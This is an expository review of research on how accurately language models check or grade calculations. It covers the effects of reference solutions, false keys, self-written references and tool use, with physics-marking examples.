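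*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and a Claude model also shared wrong answers on such science questions, and gave them with high confidence. Its sample was too small for the overlap to be statistically significant.

Checkers can agree on wrong verdicts as well as wrong solutions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts. On 84 ratings where Jev was most confident but disagreed with the human label, the language models gave the same wrong rating 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent.

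The ratings covered essays, dialogues and other text, where what counts as wrong is less certain than it is for a number. Human raters had disagreed on most of these cases, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable judgments. But the result shows that a checker with a very different design can fail on the same cases.

### How far do the MedPhysBench results carry over?

One author created MedPhysBench and wrote its code with the help of an AI assistant. No medical physicist outside the project has yet reviewed the problems or answered them under the same conditions, so there is no human score for comparison. The answer key is also imperfect. The four best solvers had nine answers marked wrong in total. Four of these followed a professional report on points where the benchmark departs from it or leaves a choice open. The other five were real errors, including three that were wrong by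 a factor of ten.

The planted errors are also simpler than many real ones. Each calculation contains at most one error, most of the errors are large, and the colleague always starts from the correct inputs. The test therefore doesn't cover cases such as a physicist copying the wrong depth from a patient's record and then doing every calculation correctly.

We also don't know whether models catch people's mistakes as well as they catch planted ones. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the nearest comparison in *RealMath-Eval*. They had four models mark 224 handwritten exam answers from high-school students, converted to text, and 224 answers that other language models wrote to the same questions while posing as students. Human experts also marked both sets. The table gives the share of answers that the model and the expert marked the same.

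| Checker | Answers written by models | Answers written by students |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% |

Every model did worse on the students' work, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. The questions were clear enough to mark consistently. A second human gave the same mark as the first on 82% of a sample of 50 student answers, and never differed by two marks or more. Gemini differed from the expert by at least two marks on 28.7% of the students' answers. Its most common mistake in these cases was giving undeserved partial credit after a calculation error.

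Untidy writing does not seem to explain the marking errors. When Mao and colleagues rewrote 72 of the least accurately marked student answers in a standard format without changing the reasoning, 88.9% of the marks were still off by two or more. The students made more varied errors than the models did, and their steps were harder for another language model to predict.

The comparison covers only 14 maths questions, and the mistakes in its model-written answers are the models' own rather than planted. It still gives a reason to expect worse results on real student work than on artificial errors. The Durham study also used three of the four checkers, and GPT-3.5 wrote its school and textbook answers. These checkers could therefore mark students' physics answers less accurately than Yeadon and colleagues measured.

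## What does a reference solution change?

A checker with a reference solution only has to decide whether two answers agree. It could reject GPT-3.5's answers about the swimming pool and the evaporated water without knowing that the total force includes the air's contribution or which latent heat to use.

Comparing an answer with a reference solution exposes differences in assumption as well as slips in arithmetic. It then matters much less whether the checker could solve the problem or would repeat the answerer's error, and the main risk is misjudging whether the two answers match. But a reference settles a disputed assumption only by showing which one the examiner chose, without showing that the choice was a good one.

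### An early result from 2023

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of a reference answer on ten maths questions. One question gives f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), which is 0. GPT-4 compared the answers of two much weaker models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, and judged each pair in both orders, for a total of 20 judgments. With the ordinary prompt, it called a wrong answer correct in 14 of them. The count fell to 6 when it reasoned in writing first, and to 3 when the prompt included a reference answer.

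GPT-4 sometimes misjudged answers to maths problems it could solve. Zheng and colleagues describe an elementary problem that it solved when asked separately but misjudged when the two answers it was judging misled it. The reference in this test was GPT-4's own answer, produced before it saw the others. The test is too small to show that a reference works better than written reasoning (3 failures against 6), but both clearly worked better than the ordinary prompt.

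*Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports that models given a reference from someone else could accurately judge answers even to questions they had previously answered incorrectly. Krumdick and colleagues found that most checkers were unreliable on such questions without a reference.

### Five models with the official solutions

Yeadon and colleagues had their five models mark the 1,151 school and textbook answers again, this time with the official solution in the prompt. All five came closer to the human marks:

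| Marker | Fractional error with the solution | Reduction from blind marking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.065 | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.070 | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.083 | 37% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.101 | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.112 | 39% |
| Average of the five models' marks | 0.083 | 35% |
| Human markers against their majority | 0.051 | – |

The error in the averaged marks fell from 0.127 to 0.083. The models also ranked the answers more like the humans did, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.89.

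The human markers had only the question and the reference answer, not the official marking schemes, so that they and the models would have the same information. But models marking blind did not see the reference answer, which gave the humans an advantage. Some of the models' improvement with a reference must therefore come from learning which answer the humans used as their standard, not from checking the physics better.

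The solutions helped only with answers that deserved less than full marks. On the 652 answers that the humans gave full marks, the error of the averaged marks rose slightly, from 0.079 to 0.084. For the overall error to fall as it did, the error on the other 499 must have dropped from about 0.19 to about 0.08. With the solutions, the models seem to have overmarked flawed answers less.

The unanimous mistakes follow the same pattern. The number of worthless answers that all five models gave full marks fell from 13 to 2, while the number of fully correct answers that all five gave zero rose from 9 to 12. The fall overstates the improvement, because a case drops out of the count as soon as one of the five models marks it differently. The rise is small enough to be due to chance.

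Yeadon and colleagues attribute the difference to the number a reference provides, which helps the model detect a wrong answer but doesn't keep it from rejecting a right answer because of its form. The model may even treat the reference as a template and judge form more strictly.

The change in instructions could also explain the result. The blind prompt told the model to assess scientific correctness, while the prompt with the solution told it to act as an audit marker, compare the answer with the solution and be strict about what earns credit. Telling the model to be strict would lower over-crediting and raise under-crediting even without a solution. Separating the two effects would require testing the strict instructions without the solution, or the solution with the milder instructions.

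### The wine jug

Even with the official solution, all five models gave full marks to two answers that the humans gave zero. One explains how to compare a hot water bottle fairly with a heated seed pack. The solution lists acceptable points but does not specify how precisely a student must express them, and the models accepted a vaguer answer than the humans did. This answer was not among the original 13 cases, which were all numerical, so at least one model must have given it a higher mark after receiving the solution.

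The other is a calculation. In Yeadon and colleagues' paraphrase, a host pushes a cork 2.00 cm across into a jug of wine, and the question asks for the force on the cork. The official answer is 5.76 × 10³ N, and GPT-3.5 gave about 5,882 N. They call GPT-3.5's answer physically incorrect because it calculated the extra force on the whole base of the jug rather than on the cork.

But the base is what the original question asks about. In OpenStax's *Problems & Exercises*, the host pounds the cork with a force of 120 N and the bottom of the jug, 14.0 cm across, breaks away. The student has to "Calculate the extra force exerted against the bottom". The wine passes the added pressure on undiminished, so the force on each surface is proportional to its area:

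120 × (14.0 / 2.00)² = 120 × 49 = 5,880 N

GPT-3.5's answer is within 0.04% of this, a difference small enough to come from rounding.

The official answer takes off the original 120 N:

5,880 − 120 = 5,760 N

In the worked solution in College Physics Answers' *OpenStax College Physics, Chapter 11, Problem 26*, "extra" means the amount by which the force on the bottom exceeds the force on the cork. *Pascal's Principle*, a University of Central Florida reprint of the chapter, gives the same number and also calls it "extra force."

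This reading is possible but not the natural one. Before the host hit the cork, the bottom already carried the weight of the wine and the pressure of the air, and the blow added 5,880 N. There is no reason to subtract the 120 N, because it was not part of the earlier load.

The key's number is therefore the more doubtful of the two, and the models were probably right to give the mark. If so, no clearly wrong numerical answer got full marks from all five models once they had the solutions.

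The marks do not show how the models reached this verdict. The models may have judged the derivation correct despite the key, since the prompt told them to credit an alternative method if it was clearly right, or they may have treated the 2.1% gap as rounding. A 2% tolerance would exclude the answer and a 3% tolerance would include it, but neither would settle what "extra" means.

### Is 9.361 the same as 9.4?

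The models were much less tolerant of the football pitch. A yard is 0.9144 m, so a 100.0 m pitch is

100.0 / 0.9144 = 109.361 yd

long, which is 9.361 yards more than the 100.0-yard field. The textbook gives 9.4. Marking blind, all five models gave 9.361 a zero, although it is only 0.4% from the key. That is about a fifth of the gap they later accepted for the wine jug.

A checker with the reference could recognize the match by rounding 9.361 to the precision of the key, which gives 9.4, or by applying a tolerance band. A 1% band runs from 9.306 to 9.494 and includes the answer, but a 0.1% band excludes it. A model told to be strict but given no tolerance has to set its own, and two models may set different ones.

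The five models may have objected to the extra digits in 9.361. The question gives both lengths to one decimal place, which supports an answer of only 9.4, and some examiners deduct marks for false precision. If so, the models were inconsistent, because they accepted all seven figures of 4,198,320 N for the pool.

Yeadon and colleagues doubt that a solution helps in cases like this, because the physics in the answer is already right. A solution with an explicit tolerance might help.

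### Recognizing the same answer in another form

Equal answers can also look different because of their notation or units. Developers often use programs with fixed rules to compare answers, and these programs reject many correct ones.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined Prime Verifier, a widely used answer checker, on maths problems with known answers. Of about 226,000 answers it had marked wrong, 38.5% were right. The researchers counted an answer as right only if two language models agreed that it was, and they found one mistake when they checked 200 of these by hand. The most common cause of Prime Verifier's errors was ordinary words in the answer or the key. The next was formatting, followed by differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

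These rejections matter when the program supplies the rewards in training. Early in one training run, Prime Verifier found no correct attempt on 50% of the problems, while language models found none on only 35%. So for 15% of the problems, the model being trained had produced at least one correct solution but received no reward.

*Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Yosef, Anschel and colleagues, 2026) shows similar failures in two popular evaluation tools, Lighteval and SimpleRL, and proposes using a language model for the comparison.

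Language models are good but not perfect at checking answers against a reference. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 2,000 answers with references, half of them right. It also included a harder set of 1,000 answers, where five strong open models had split three to two on whether the answer was right. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Checker | Numbers | Algebraic expressions | Numbers in the hard set |
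|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.0 | 94.8 | 84.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.0 | 92.6 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 90.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.8 | 77.8 | 54.4 |
| Rule-based program | 85.6 | 75.6 | 84.5 |

The best models clearly beat the program on ordinary numbers. The program matched them on the hard set, but that set favours the program because Yan and colleagues chose its cases for being difficult for language models. Very small models could not do the task. Llama 3.2 1B was right on 44% of the ordinary numbers, which is worse than tossing a coin.

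A reference does not prevent over-crediting either. Yan and colleagues noticed that the larger models tended to err by accepting wrong answers. Because 709 of the 1,000 answers in the hard set are wrong, a checker that rejected everything would score 70.9%, just below GPT-4o's 72.6% across all types of answer.

In other tasks, models with a reference are too harsh. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) had a language model compare GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with the official ones. Judged against human raters, the model wrongly rejected 10.8% of all the answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. It therefore rejected 15% of the correct answers (the false-alarm rate) and 97% of the wrong ones (the detection rate). Some of the rejected answers agreed with the official one but were less specific. Whether a checker with a reference is too lenient or too harsh therefore seems to depend on the material.

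### Too generous or too harsh without a reference?

Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, compared verdicts with and without a reference on open-ended questions in three languages. Without one, the checkers tended to accept wrong answers, which fits Girrbach and colleagues' explanation that most answers seem good in isolation. Adding the reference reversed as many as 85% of the right-or-wrong verdicts in some settings, though the effect was typically smaller. The changes generally agreed with human judgments on a sample. They advise trying a checker on a sample of questions with known answers before relying on it for questions without them.

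*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash was too harsh when checking answers to factual questions. The model judged 500 pairs of answers, each with one right and one invented answer. Its balanced accuracy was 0.645 when it saw only the question and the answer, 0.852 when it also saw a passage containing the relevant facts, and 0.919 when it saw the reference answer instead of the passage. Two repeats with the reference answer gave almost the same result.

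Part of this gain is mechanical, because a right answer in this test repeats the reference and the model could accept it by matching the words. Its false-alarm rate fell from 54% without help to 4.4% with the reference. Its detection rate for invented answers rose much less, from about 83%, as implied by the balanced accuracy of 0.645, to 88.2%. Kumar and colleagues consider detection the fairer measure, and there the reference is only about three points better than the passage, which gave 85.0%. Word matching would not help a model accept a physics answer of 9.361 yards, because that answer does not repeat the key.

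The model's false alarms without help may have come from its own memory. When Kumar and colleagues removed the question and showed the model only the answer, it rejected 20% of the right answers instead of 54%. They suggest the question led the model to think of its own answer, which it then treated as the key. But the two prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not be the whole cause. The false alarms of several weaker models in MedPhysBench probably also came from answers the models thought of themselves.

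### When the reference is one of many right answers

Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison on news summaries, where a reference made the model's results worse. The model had to find which sentences in a summary contained errors, and the reference was a human-written summary of the same article.

| What the model saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
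|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| The article | 0.769 | 31% |
| The reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| The article and the reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

Giving the model only the reference worked no better than giving it nothing, and adding the reference to the article removed most of the article's benefit. The model found more of the errors with both texts than with the article alone (93% against 84%), but it also flagged more than twice as many correct sentences. Kumar and colleagues think it flagged true statements that the reference left out, since two good summaries can include different facts. They had predicted this harm before running the tests, and they found it with one model and one collection of summaries.

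Some physics questions are more like summaries than like calculations. One of the answers that all five Durham models wrongly rejected when marking blind was an estimate of how many books fit in a library with 3,500 m² of floor, corridors 1.5 m wide and shelves eight high. Each book is 4 cm wide. The textbook's answer is 600,000, but the result depends on the layout. Suppose that the shelves are 25 cm deep and stand back to back. Each double row and its corridor then take up 2 m of width:

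3,500 / 2 = 1,750 m of double rows
1,750 × 2 × 8 = 28,000 m of shelf
28,000 / 0.04 = 700,000 books

With single rows, each row and its corridor take up 1.75 m, and the same calculation gives 400,000 books. Both estimates are sensible, but a 1% tolerance band around the textbook's answer would reject them. A useful reference for this question would be a range, or a statement that any answer of the right order of magnitude earns the mark.

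Partial credit raises a similar difficulty, because a reference solution shows what earns full marks but not how much a partly correct answer is worth. Yeadon and colleagues cite a study by Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk of a thermodynamics exam taken by 252 students, in which finely divided marking rubrics made AI grading less accurate. They also cite work by Chen and Wan in which models gave partial credit for physics explanations almost as accurately as humans. So more detailed guidance can make grading less accurate, but it does not always do so.

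The Durham results are weak evidence about long answers, because most of the questions with solutions carry only one or two marks. Within that range, questions worth more were still harder to mark even with solutions, since the number of marks available explained about as much of the variation in error as under blind marking.

Yeadon and colleagues also tried marking guidance on physics essays, which have no single right answer. The guidance listed course content and ideas that a student might include. It reduced GPT-5.2's average error from 11.0 to 8.7 marks out of 100 but raised Grok's from 9.6 to 14.5. It did not bring the models' rankings of the essays closer to the humans' rankings, though the five human markers hardly agreed with each other, with an average correlation of only 0.05 between pairs of markers.

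## What if the reference is wrong, or the model writes its own?

A checker that trusts a reference solution repeats its mistakes. In the wire example, suppose the answer key misprints the stretch as 12 mm instead of 1.2 mm. The checker will reject the correct answer and accept 12 mm from the student who converted the area wrongly.

Real references contain such mistakes. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The area is 3, but GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, got 0 and concluded that the three points lie on a straight line.

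### Marking with false solutions

Yeadon and colleagues gave their five models false solutions. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 alter the official solutions to the school and textbook questions in one of five ways: a tenfold error, a flipped sign, a doubled number, a non-zero value in place of zero, or a different option in a multiple-choice question. The altered solution had to differ clearly from the true one but keep its format.

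| Marker | Fractional error with false solutions | Rank correlation with true solutions | Rank correlation with false solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.216 | 0.873 | 0.744 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.249 | 0.885 | 0.719 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.369 | 0.817 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.381 | 0.863 | 0.640 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.384 | 0.828 | 0.619 |
| Average of the five models' marks | 0.316 | 0.885 | 0.772 |

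With a false solution, each model's error was at least roughly double its error with no solution. The false solution probably did most of its harm to the marks of correct answers, because a wrong answer usually disagrees with a false solution too and still gets the low mark it deserves.

The models' rankings of the answers still resembled the humans' rankings, which suggests that the models didn't follow the false solutions completely. If they had, right and wrong answers alike would have received scores near zero, with little difference to rank them by.

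### Did the models defer, or did they do as they were told?

Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the models defer to a solution instead of evaluating the physics independently. In the most striking cases, every model gave zero to a fully correct answer. These five questions were each worth several marks and included multi-step calculations, derivations and data interpretation.

Five is surprisingly low, because all five models had given 12 fully correct answers a mark of zero even with the true solutions, and false solutions should raise that number. The count may leave out one-mark questions, since all five are multi-mark questions. On a one-mark question, an answer that disagrees with the solution can't earn credit for anything else.

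The prompt may also explain the low marks. As with the true solutions, it instructed the models to compare each answer with the solution and be strict, without suggesting that the solution could be wrong. It allowed credit for alternative methods, but an answer that used the solution's method and reached a different number would not clearly qualify. The models could return only a mark, so they could not report a suspected error. They may have detected that a solution was false and applied it anyway.

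They did not apply it consistently, though. On the 652 answers that the humans had given full marks, the models' errors ranged from about 0.29 to 0.60, where an error of 1 would mean giving zero every time. Even the harshest model therefore awarded these answers about 40% of the marks on average.

Some of those marks may have gone to answers whose "false" solution was still mostly true. None of the five alterations suits a question answered in words, such as how to compare a hot water bottle fairly with a heated seed pack. A long derivation with a wrong last line still justifies marks for the earlier steps. In other cases, the models probably identified a correct answer and gave it marks despite the false solution.

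The pilot with DeepSeek's models also included true and false solutions. The fractional errors were:

| Method | True solutions | False solutions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, mark only | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, written steps and then the mark | 0.066 | 0.253 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 0.125 | 0.391 |

Written steps reduced the error with false solutions by about a third. DeepSeek-Reasoner, which reasons before every answer, had a larger error than any of the five main models. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that written steps let a model detect a conflict between the solution and its own knowledge of physics, while DeepSeek-Reasoner uses its longer reasoning to elaborate the comparison with the solution.

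The Reasoner may instead have followed the instruction to be strict more closely. It was also the least accurate of the three when given true solutions, where excessive strictness would lower accuracy but deferring to the solution should do little harm. Either way, the difference from the mark-only version is small (0.022), so it is weak evidence that built-in reasoning makes models more deferential.

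### When models ignore the reference

*Judging Against the Reference* reports what looks like the opposite problem, in which models disregard a reference that contradicts what they learned in training. The researchers took factual questions from four public collections, one of them about science, and replaced each reference with a false one. They then prepared two answers to each question, one true and one that agreed with the false reference. For example, they changed the reference for the number of University of California schools from 10, the true answer, to 126.

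Some of the false references were random answers of the right type, such as 126. GPT-5 wrote the others to be believable, such as a claim that Iceland is made up of glaciers instead of volcanoes. Thirteen models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families then graded the answers against the references. A verdict counted as right if it followed the reference, so a model was supposed to reject the true answer and accept the false one. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that followed the reference on the science questions for five of the models.

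| Checker | Random reference: true answers rejected | Random reference: matching false answers accepted | Believable reference: true answers rejected | Believable reference: matching false answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 14.0 | 93.7 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.1 | 30.3 | 63.5 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 83.9 | 14.7 | 63.4 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3 30B with reasoning | 74.6 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 97.2 |
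| GPT-5 | 91.8 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 99.8 |

GPT-4o rejected true answers that disagreed with a false reference at least 85% of the time in all four collections. The Durham models often did the same. When the reference was random, GPT-4o accepted only 14% of the false answers that matched it.

GPT-4o therefore seems to have accepted an answer only when both the reference and its own knowledge supported it. When the reference was false, neither the correct answer nor the wrong answer that matched the reference had both kinds of support, so GPT-4o rejected most answers of either kind. The same rule would explain why correct answers lost marks in the Durham study. Few wrong answers in that study happened to match the false solutions, so it could hardly have detected the other failure, which is accepting a wrong answer because it matches a false solution.

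The two studies' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions do. But the rule does not fit every model. Llama accepted more than half of the true answers when the reference was random, so it relied on its own knowledge even in the situation that resembles Durham's.

Krumdick and colleagues got results closer to Durham's. They edited correct references by hand to make them wrong, and their checkers then rejected correct answers at a very high rate. A reference taken from an unrelated question did much less harm, presumably because the checkers could detect that it was irrelevant. In a few cases, a checker identified the reference as wrong and accepted the correct answer.

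### Why a model follows one false reference and overrides another

One reason is how strongly the model believes its own answer. *Judging Against the Reference* includes three tests of this:

- When the false reference was the wrong answer that the model itself had given, the model graded almost as accurately as it did with true references. It could follow the instructions when they did not conflict with its beliefs.
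- Models disregarded false references to famous people more often than references to obscure ones. A model presumably has less doubt that Dwayne Johnson did not play the Elephant Man than it would about an actor it hardly knows.
- Models followed false references more readily on facts that change quickly than on facts that never change.

Models may also hold weaker beliefs about calculations than about facts. A model can recall who played the Elephant Man, but it has to work out the force on the bottom of a swimming pool. If it returns only a mark, it may never calculate its own number to compare with the solution. This would help explain why the Durham models followed so many false solutions, but neither study tested it. One used only factual questions and the other only physics, with different models and prompts.

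The grading instructions also matter, at least for GPT-4o. On the science questions, its accuracy was 49 points lower with random false references than with true ones. Telling it to judge only by the reference, even where this differed from its own knowledge, reduced the gap to 34 points. Adding worked examples of the desired behaviour left the gap at 49 points, and another published grading prompt widened it to 74.

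Asking GPT-4o to reason in writing increased the loss to 66 points. The researchers read 50 cases where reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the model had overridden the reference with its own knowledge. In one case, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and both the reference and the answer were "Bing Russell". GPT-4o noted that the reference was incorrect, named Shere Khan as the real enemy and rejected the answer.

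In the Durham study, overriding a false solution would have counted as a success. Written reasoning may have made the model rely more on its own answer in both studies. If so, it improved DeepSeek's score and lowered GPT-4o's because the two studies counted opposite behaviors as correct. With believable false references, however, reasoning reduced GPT-4o's loss from 22 points to 18, so the effect also depends on how obviously false the reference is.

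*Judging Against the Reference* calls the failure a fundamental limitation of language models as checkers. The results for GPT-5 do not support this, since its accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points in any collection. The Durham models came out later than GPT-5 and may be better at following instructions than GPT-4o was.

A direct test would be to give the Durham models the false key of 12 mm for the stretched wire and ask them to mark both 1.2 mm and 12 mm, first with the original prompt and then with one that invites them to question the key. If the second prompt restored the marks for 1.2 mm, the models had been following instructions when they rejected it. If it didn't, they had probably not checked the key.

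Models also occasionally override a reference that is not false. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a hand check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which found one error. The model had ignored the reference and accepted an answer that was correct under a more obvious reading of the question. Accepting such an answer could be fairer in an exam.

### References that the checker writes itself

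When no reference exists, a model can solve the problem first and use its own solution as the reference. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eleven models as checkers and answers from three weaker models. Each checker first answered the question without seeing the answer under review. It then received both answers, with its own labelled as the reference.

The ordinary prompt in the comparison also included an instruction to solve the problem before giving a verdict. The main difference is that with that prompt, the checker could already see the other answer while solving the problem.

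That seems to have made it too generous. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, checkers using the ordinary prompt overestimated the share of correct answers by 11 to 22 percentage points. They often accepted wrong answers to questions they could answer themselves. On these cases, their F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.46 to 0.75, but rose to between 0.78 and 0.97 when they used their own answers as references. GPT-4's mistake on an elementary problem in Zheng and colleagues' early test fits this pattern, since it could solve the problem until it saw the wrong answers.

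The method made verdicts worse on questions the checker had answered wrongly. On MMLU Pro, it improved overall results only for models that answered more than about half the questions correctly, and Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to vary between tests. With the method, the quality of a checker's verdicts depended much more on whether it could solve the problem. The correlation between the two rose by about 0.35 on average, after controlling for whether the answer under review was right.

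The wire example shows what happens in each case if the checker simply compares the two answers:

| Checker's own answer | Answer under review | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (1.2 mm) | Right (1.2 mm) | Accept | Correct verdict |
| Right (1.2 mm) | Wrong (12 mm) | Reject | Correct verdict |
| Wrong (12 mm) | Right (1.2 mm) | Reject | Under-crediting |
| Wrong (12 mm) | Wrong (12 mm or 4.7 mm) | Accept 12 mm, reject 4.7 mm | Over-crediting if the two errors match, otherwise a correct verdict |

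A self-written reference helps most in the second row. If the Durham models accepted a tenfold error because they had skipped the calculation, writing a solution first should expose the error. The method cannot fix the shared errors in the fourth row. A model that leaves out the air above the swimming pool would write 4,198,320 N as its reference and find that GPT-3.5's answer matches it.

Two wrong answers to a calculation are less likely to match than two wrong answers to a multiple-choice question. So if a checker writes a wrong reference for a calculation, it will reject most answers, whether they are right or wrong.

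### A strong checker or a good reference?

Krumdick and colleagues compared references that models wrote themselves with ones that people had written or corrected. The table shows how closely the checkers agreed with the analysts (Cohen's kappa) when the checkers marked one answer at a time.

| Checker | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
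| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Phi 4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest of these models, agreed with the analysts more when it had human references (0.63) than GPT-4o did with its own (0.52). Krumdick and colleagues present this as a reason to invest in good references, but the result did not hold when the checkers had to choose the better of two answers. There, GPT-4o scored 0.64 with its own references and Qwen scored 0.56 with human ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The analysts had also used the human references when they labelled the answers, which would favour any checker that used them too.

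In the same test with pairs of answers, giving GPT-4o its own references raised agreement from 0.51 to 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly, but agreement fell from 0.28 to 0.14 on questions it had answered wrongly. The fall is within the margin of error, but both changes are in the direction that Lin and colleagues' results would predict. Human references raised agreement on the questions it had answered wrongly to 0.80.

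A reference doesn't have to come from a person to be useful. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its answers worked nearly as well as references as the human ones did:

| Reference | Agreement with the analysts |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and judged correct by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 |

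The difference between the first two rows is not statistically significant. A department without solutions could therefore have a model draft them and an academic check them, which should take less time than writing them from scratch. The check is essential because a wrong reference did more harm here than no reference.

Checking the draft reference also matters when a model grades its own answers. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, models accepted wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves. The gap was especially large when they used their own references or none, probably because they made the same errors in answering and grading.

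## How can a model check a calculation when no solution exists?

For an exam, a model can draft a reference solution and an academic can check it, which works well because many students answer the same question. This is less practical for a treatment plan or a new research result, since each needs its own solution. Without a reference solution, a model can still get evidence beyond its own impression of the answer by running the calculation as a program, comparing its verdict with those of other models, or testing the candidate solution on related problems. Researchers can also examine the probabilities the model assigned to different marks.

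### Running the calculation as a program

A model that writes a program chooses the formula and the inputs but leaves the arithmetic to the computer. In the wire example, a program that converts units with a standard library turns 1.0 mm² into 10⁻⁶ m² and gets 1.2 mm, which shows that the student's 12 mm is wrong. If the model does the conversion itself and enters 10⁻⁷ m², the program also gets 12 mm.

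In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) had models answer 436 textbook problems by writing a Python function for each, which a computer ran. An answer within 5% of the reference value counted as correct. GPT-5.5 with reasoning did best, getting 97.6% right, and Qwen2.5 72B got 41.1%. The test measured solving rather than checking, but a model that checks an answer by recomputing it also has to solve the problem.

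Letting models write code changed their overall accuracy by no more than about three points compared with answering in prose. Code helped most when a calculation had to be repeated, such as finding a particle's diameter when one term in the equation depends on that diameter. In prose, models often substituted a value once and stopped, while a program could repeat the step until the result converged.

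The strongest models' remaining errors came mostly from choosing the wrong method. Ran and colleagues changed one condition in some problems so that the usual method no longer applied. When a model could solve the original problem, its failure rate on the changed version ranged from 36% for weak models to 3% for strong ones. In the clearest case, seven of nine model setups gave the same wrong number, which the researchers had predicted, so comparing those seven answers with each other would not have caught the error.

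The same limit applies to the wrong answers discussed in earlier sections:

| Wrong answer | Mistake | What a checker's program would find |
|---|---|---|
| The wire stretches by 12 mm | Area converted wrongly | 1.2 mm, if a library converts the units |
| The force on the pool is 4,198,320 N | Air left out | The same number, if the program also leaves out the air |
| 2.76 kg of water evaporates | Latent heat for boiling water | 2.78 kg with the same latent heat, which a 1% tolerance accepts |
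| The treatment needs 317 monitor units | Distance correction left out | 317, if the program also leaves out the correction |

A program makes a wrong assumption easier for a person to find. One of Ran and colleagues' problems is to calculate how emissions spread on an overcast night, using a set of coefficients named after Turner. GPT-5.5 named these coefficients in its answer but used a different set in its code. Someone reading only the explanation would have missed this.

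The program has to actually run, though. Ran and colleagues found ten responses, all from smaller models, that described a calculation the model had never executed. Software that itself runs the code and records the output prevents this.

A person can also run the program again with different inputs. If the depth of the pool is set to zero, GPT-3.5's formula gives a force of zero, but air still presses on the bottom of an empty pool with about 2.4 × 10⁷ N. *SciIF* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problem-solving, automates checks of such limiting cases, units and numerical equality. But a limiting case only helps if the checker knows the correct result for it, and a model that leaves out air pressure would accept a force of zero.

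### What happens when checkers get tools?

*CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) gave a small model a Python interpreter and a unit converter. The model was right 91.9% of the time on the harder part of VerifyBench, which tests comparing answers with references, against 88.7% for OpenAI's o3 without tools. The model also needed training to use its tools well. Without initial training on examples of tool use, it often got stuck calling tools repeatedly. After that training, 76.9% of the verdicts that involved a tool were right, and further reinforcement learning raised this to 90.0%.

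CoSineVerifier still needs a reference, so its results show that tools help a model recognize equivalent answers. Tools can also help a model judge responses more generally. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a judge trained to run code beat judges that reasoned only in text by up to 6.4% when rating single responses and 7.7% when comparing two.

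How much external tools help depends on what the judge could already do. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers et al., 2025) describes a system that first decides whether a response needs a web search, a code test or an arithmetic check, then runs the chosen tools and compares two responses using the results. The tools improved the judgments in many cases but not all. On long factual answers, they raised GPT-4o's agreement with the correct choice from 63% to 81% with a simple prompt. With a more detailed prompt that also asked the model to write its own response, agreement was already 78% without tools, and the tools added only two points.

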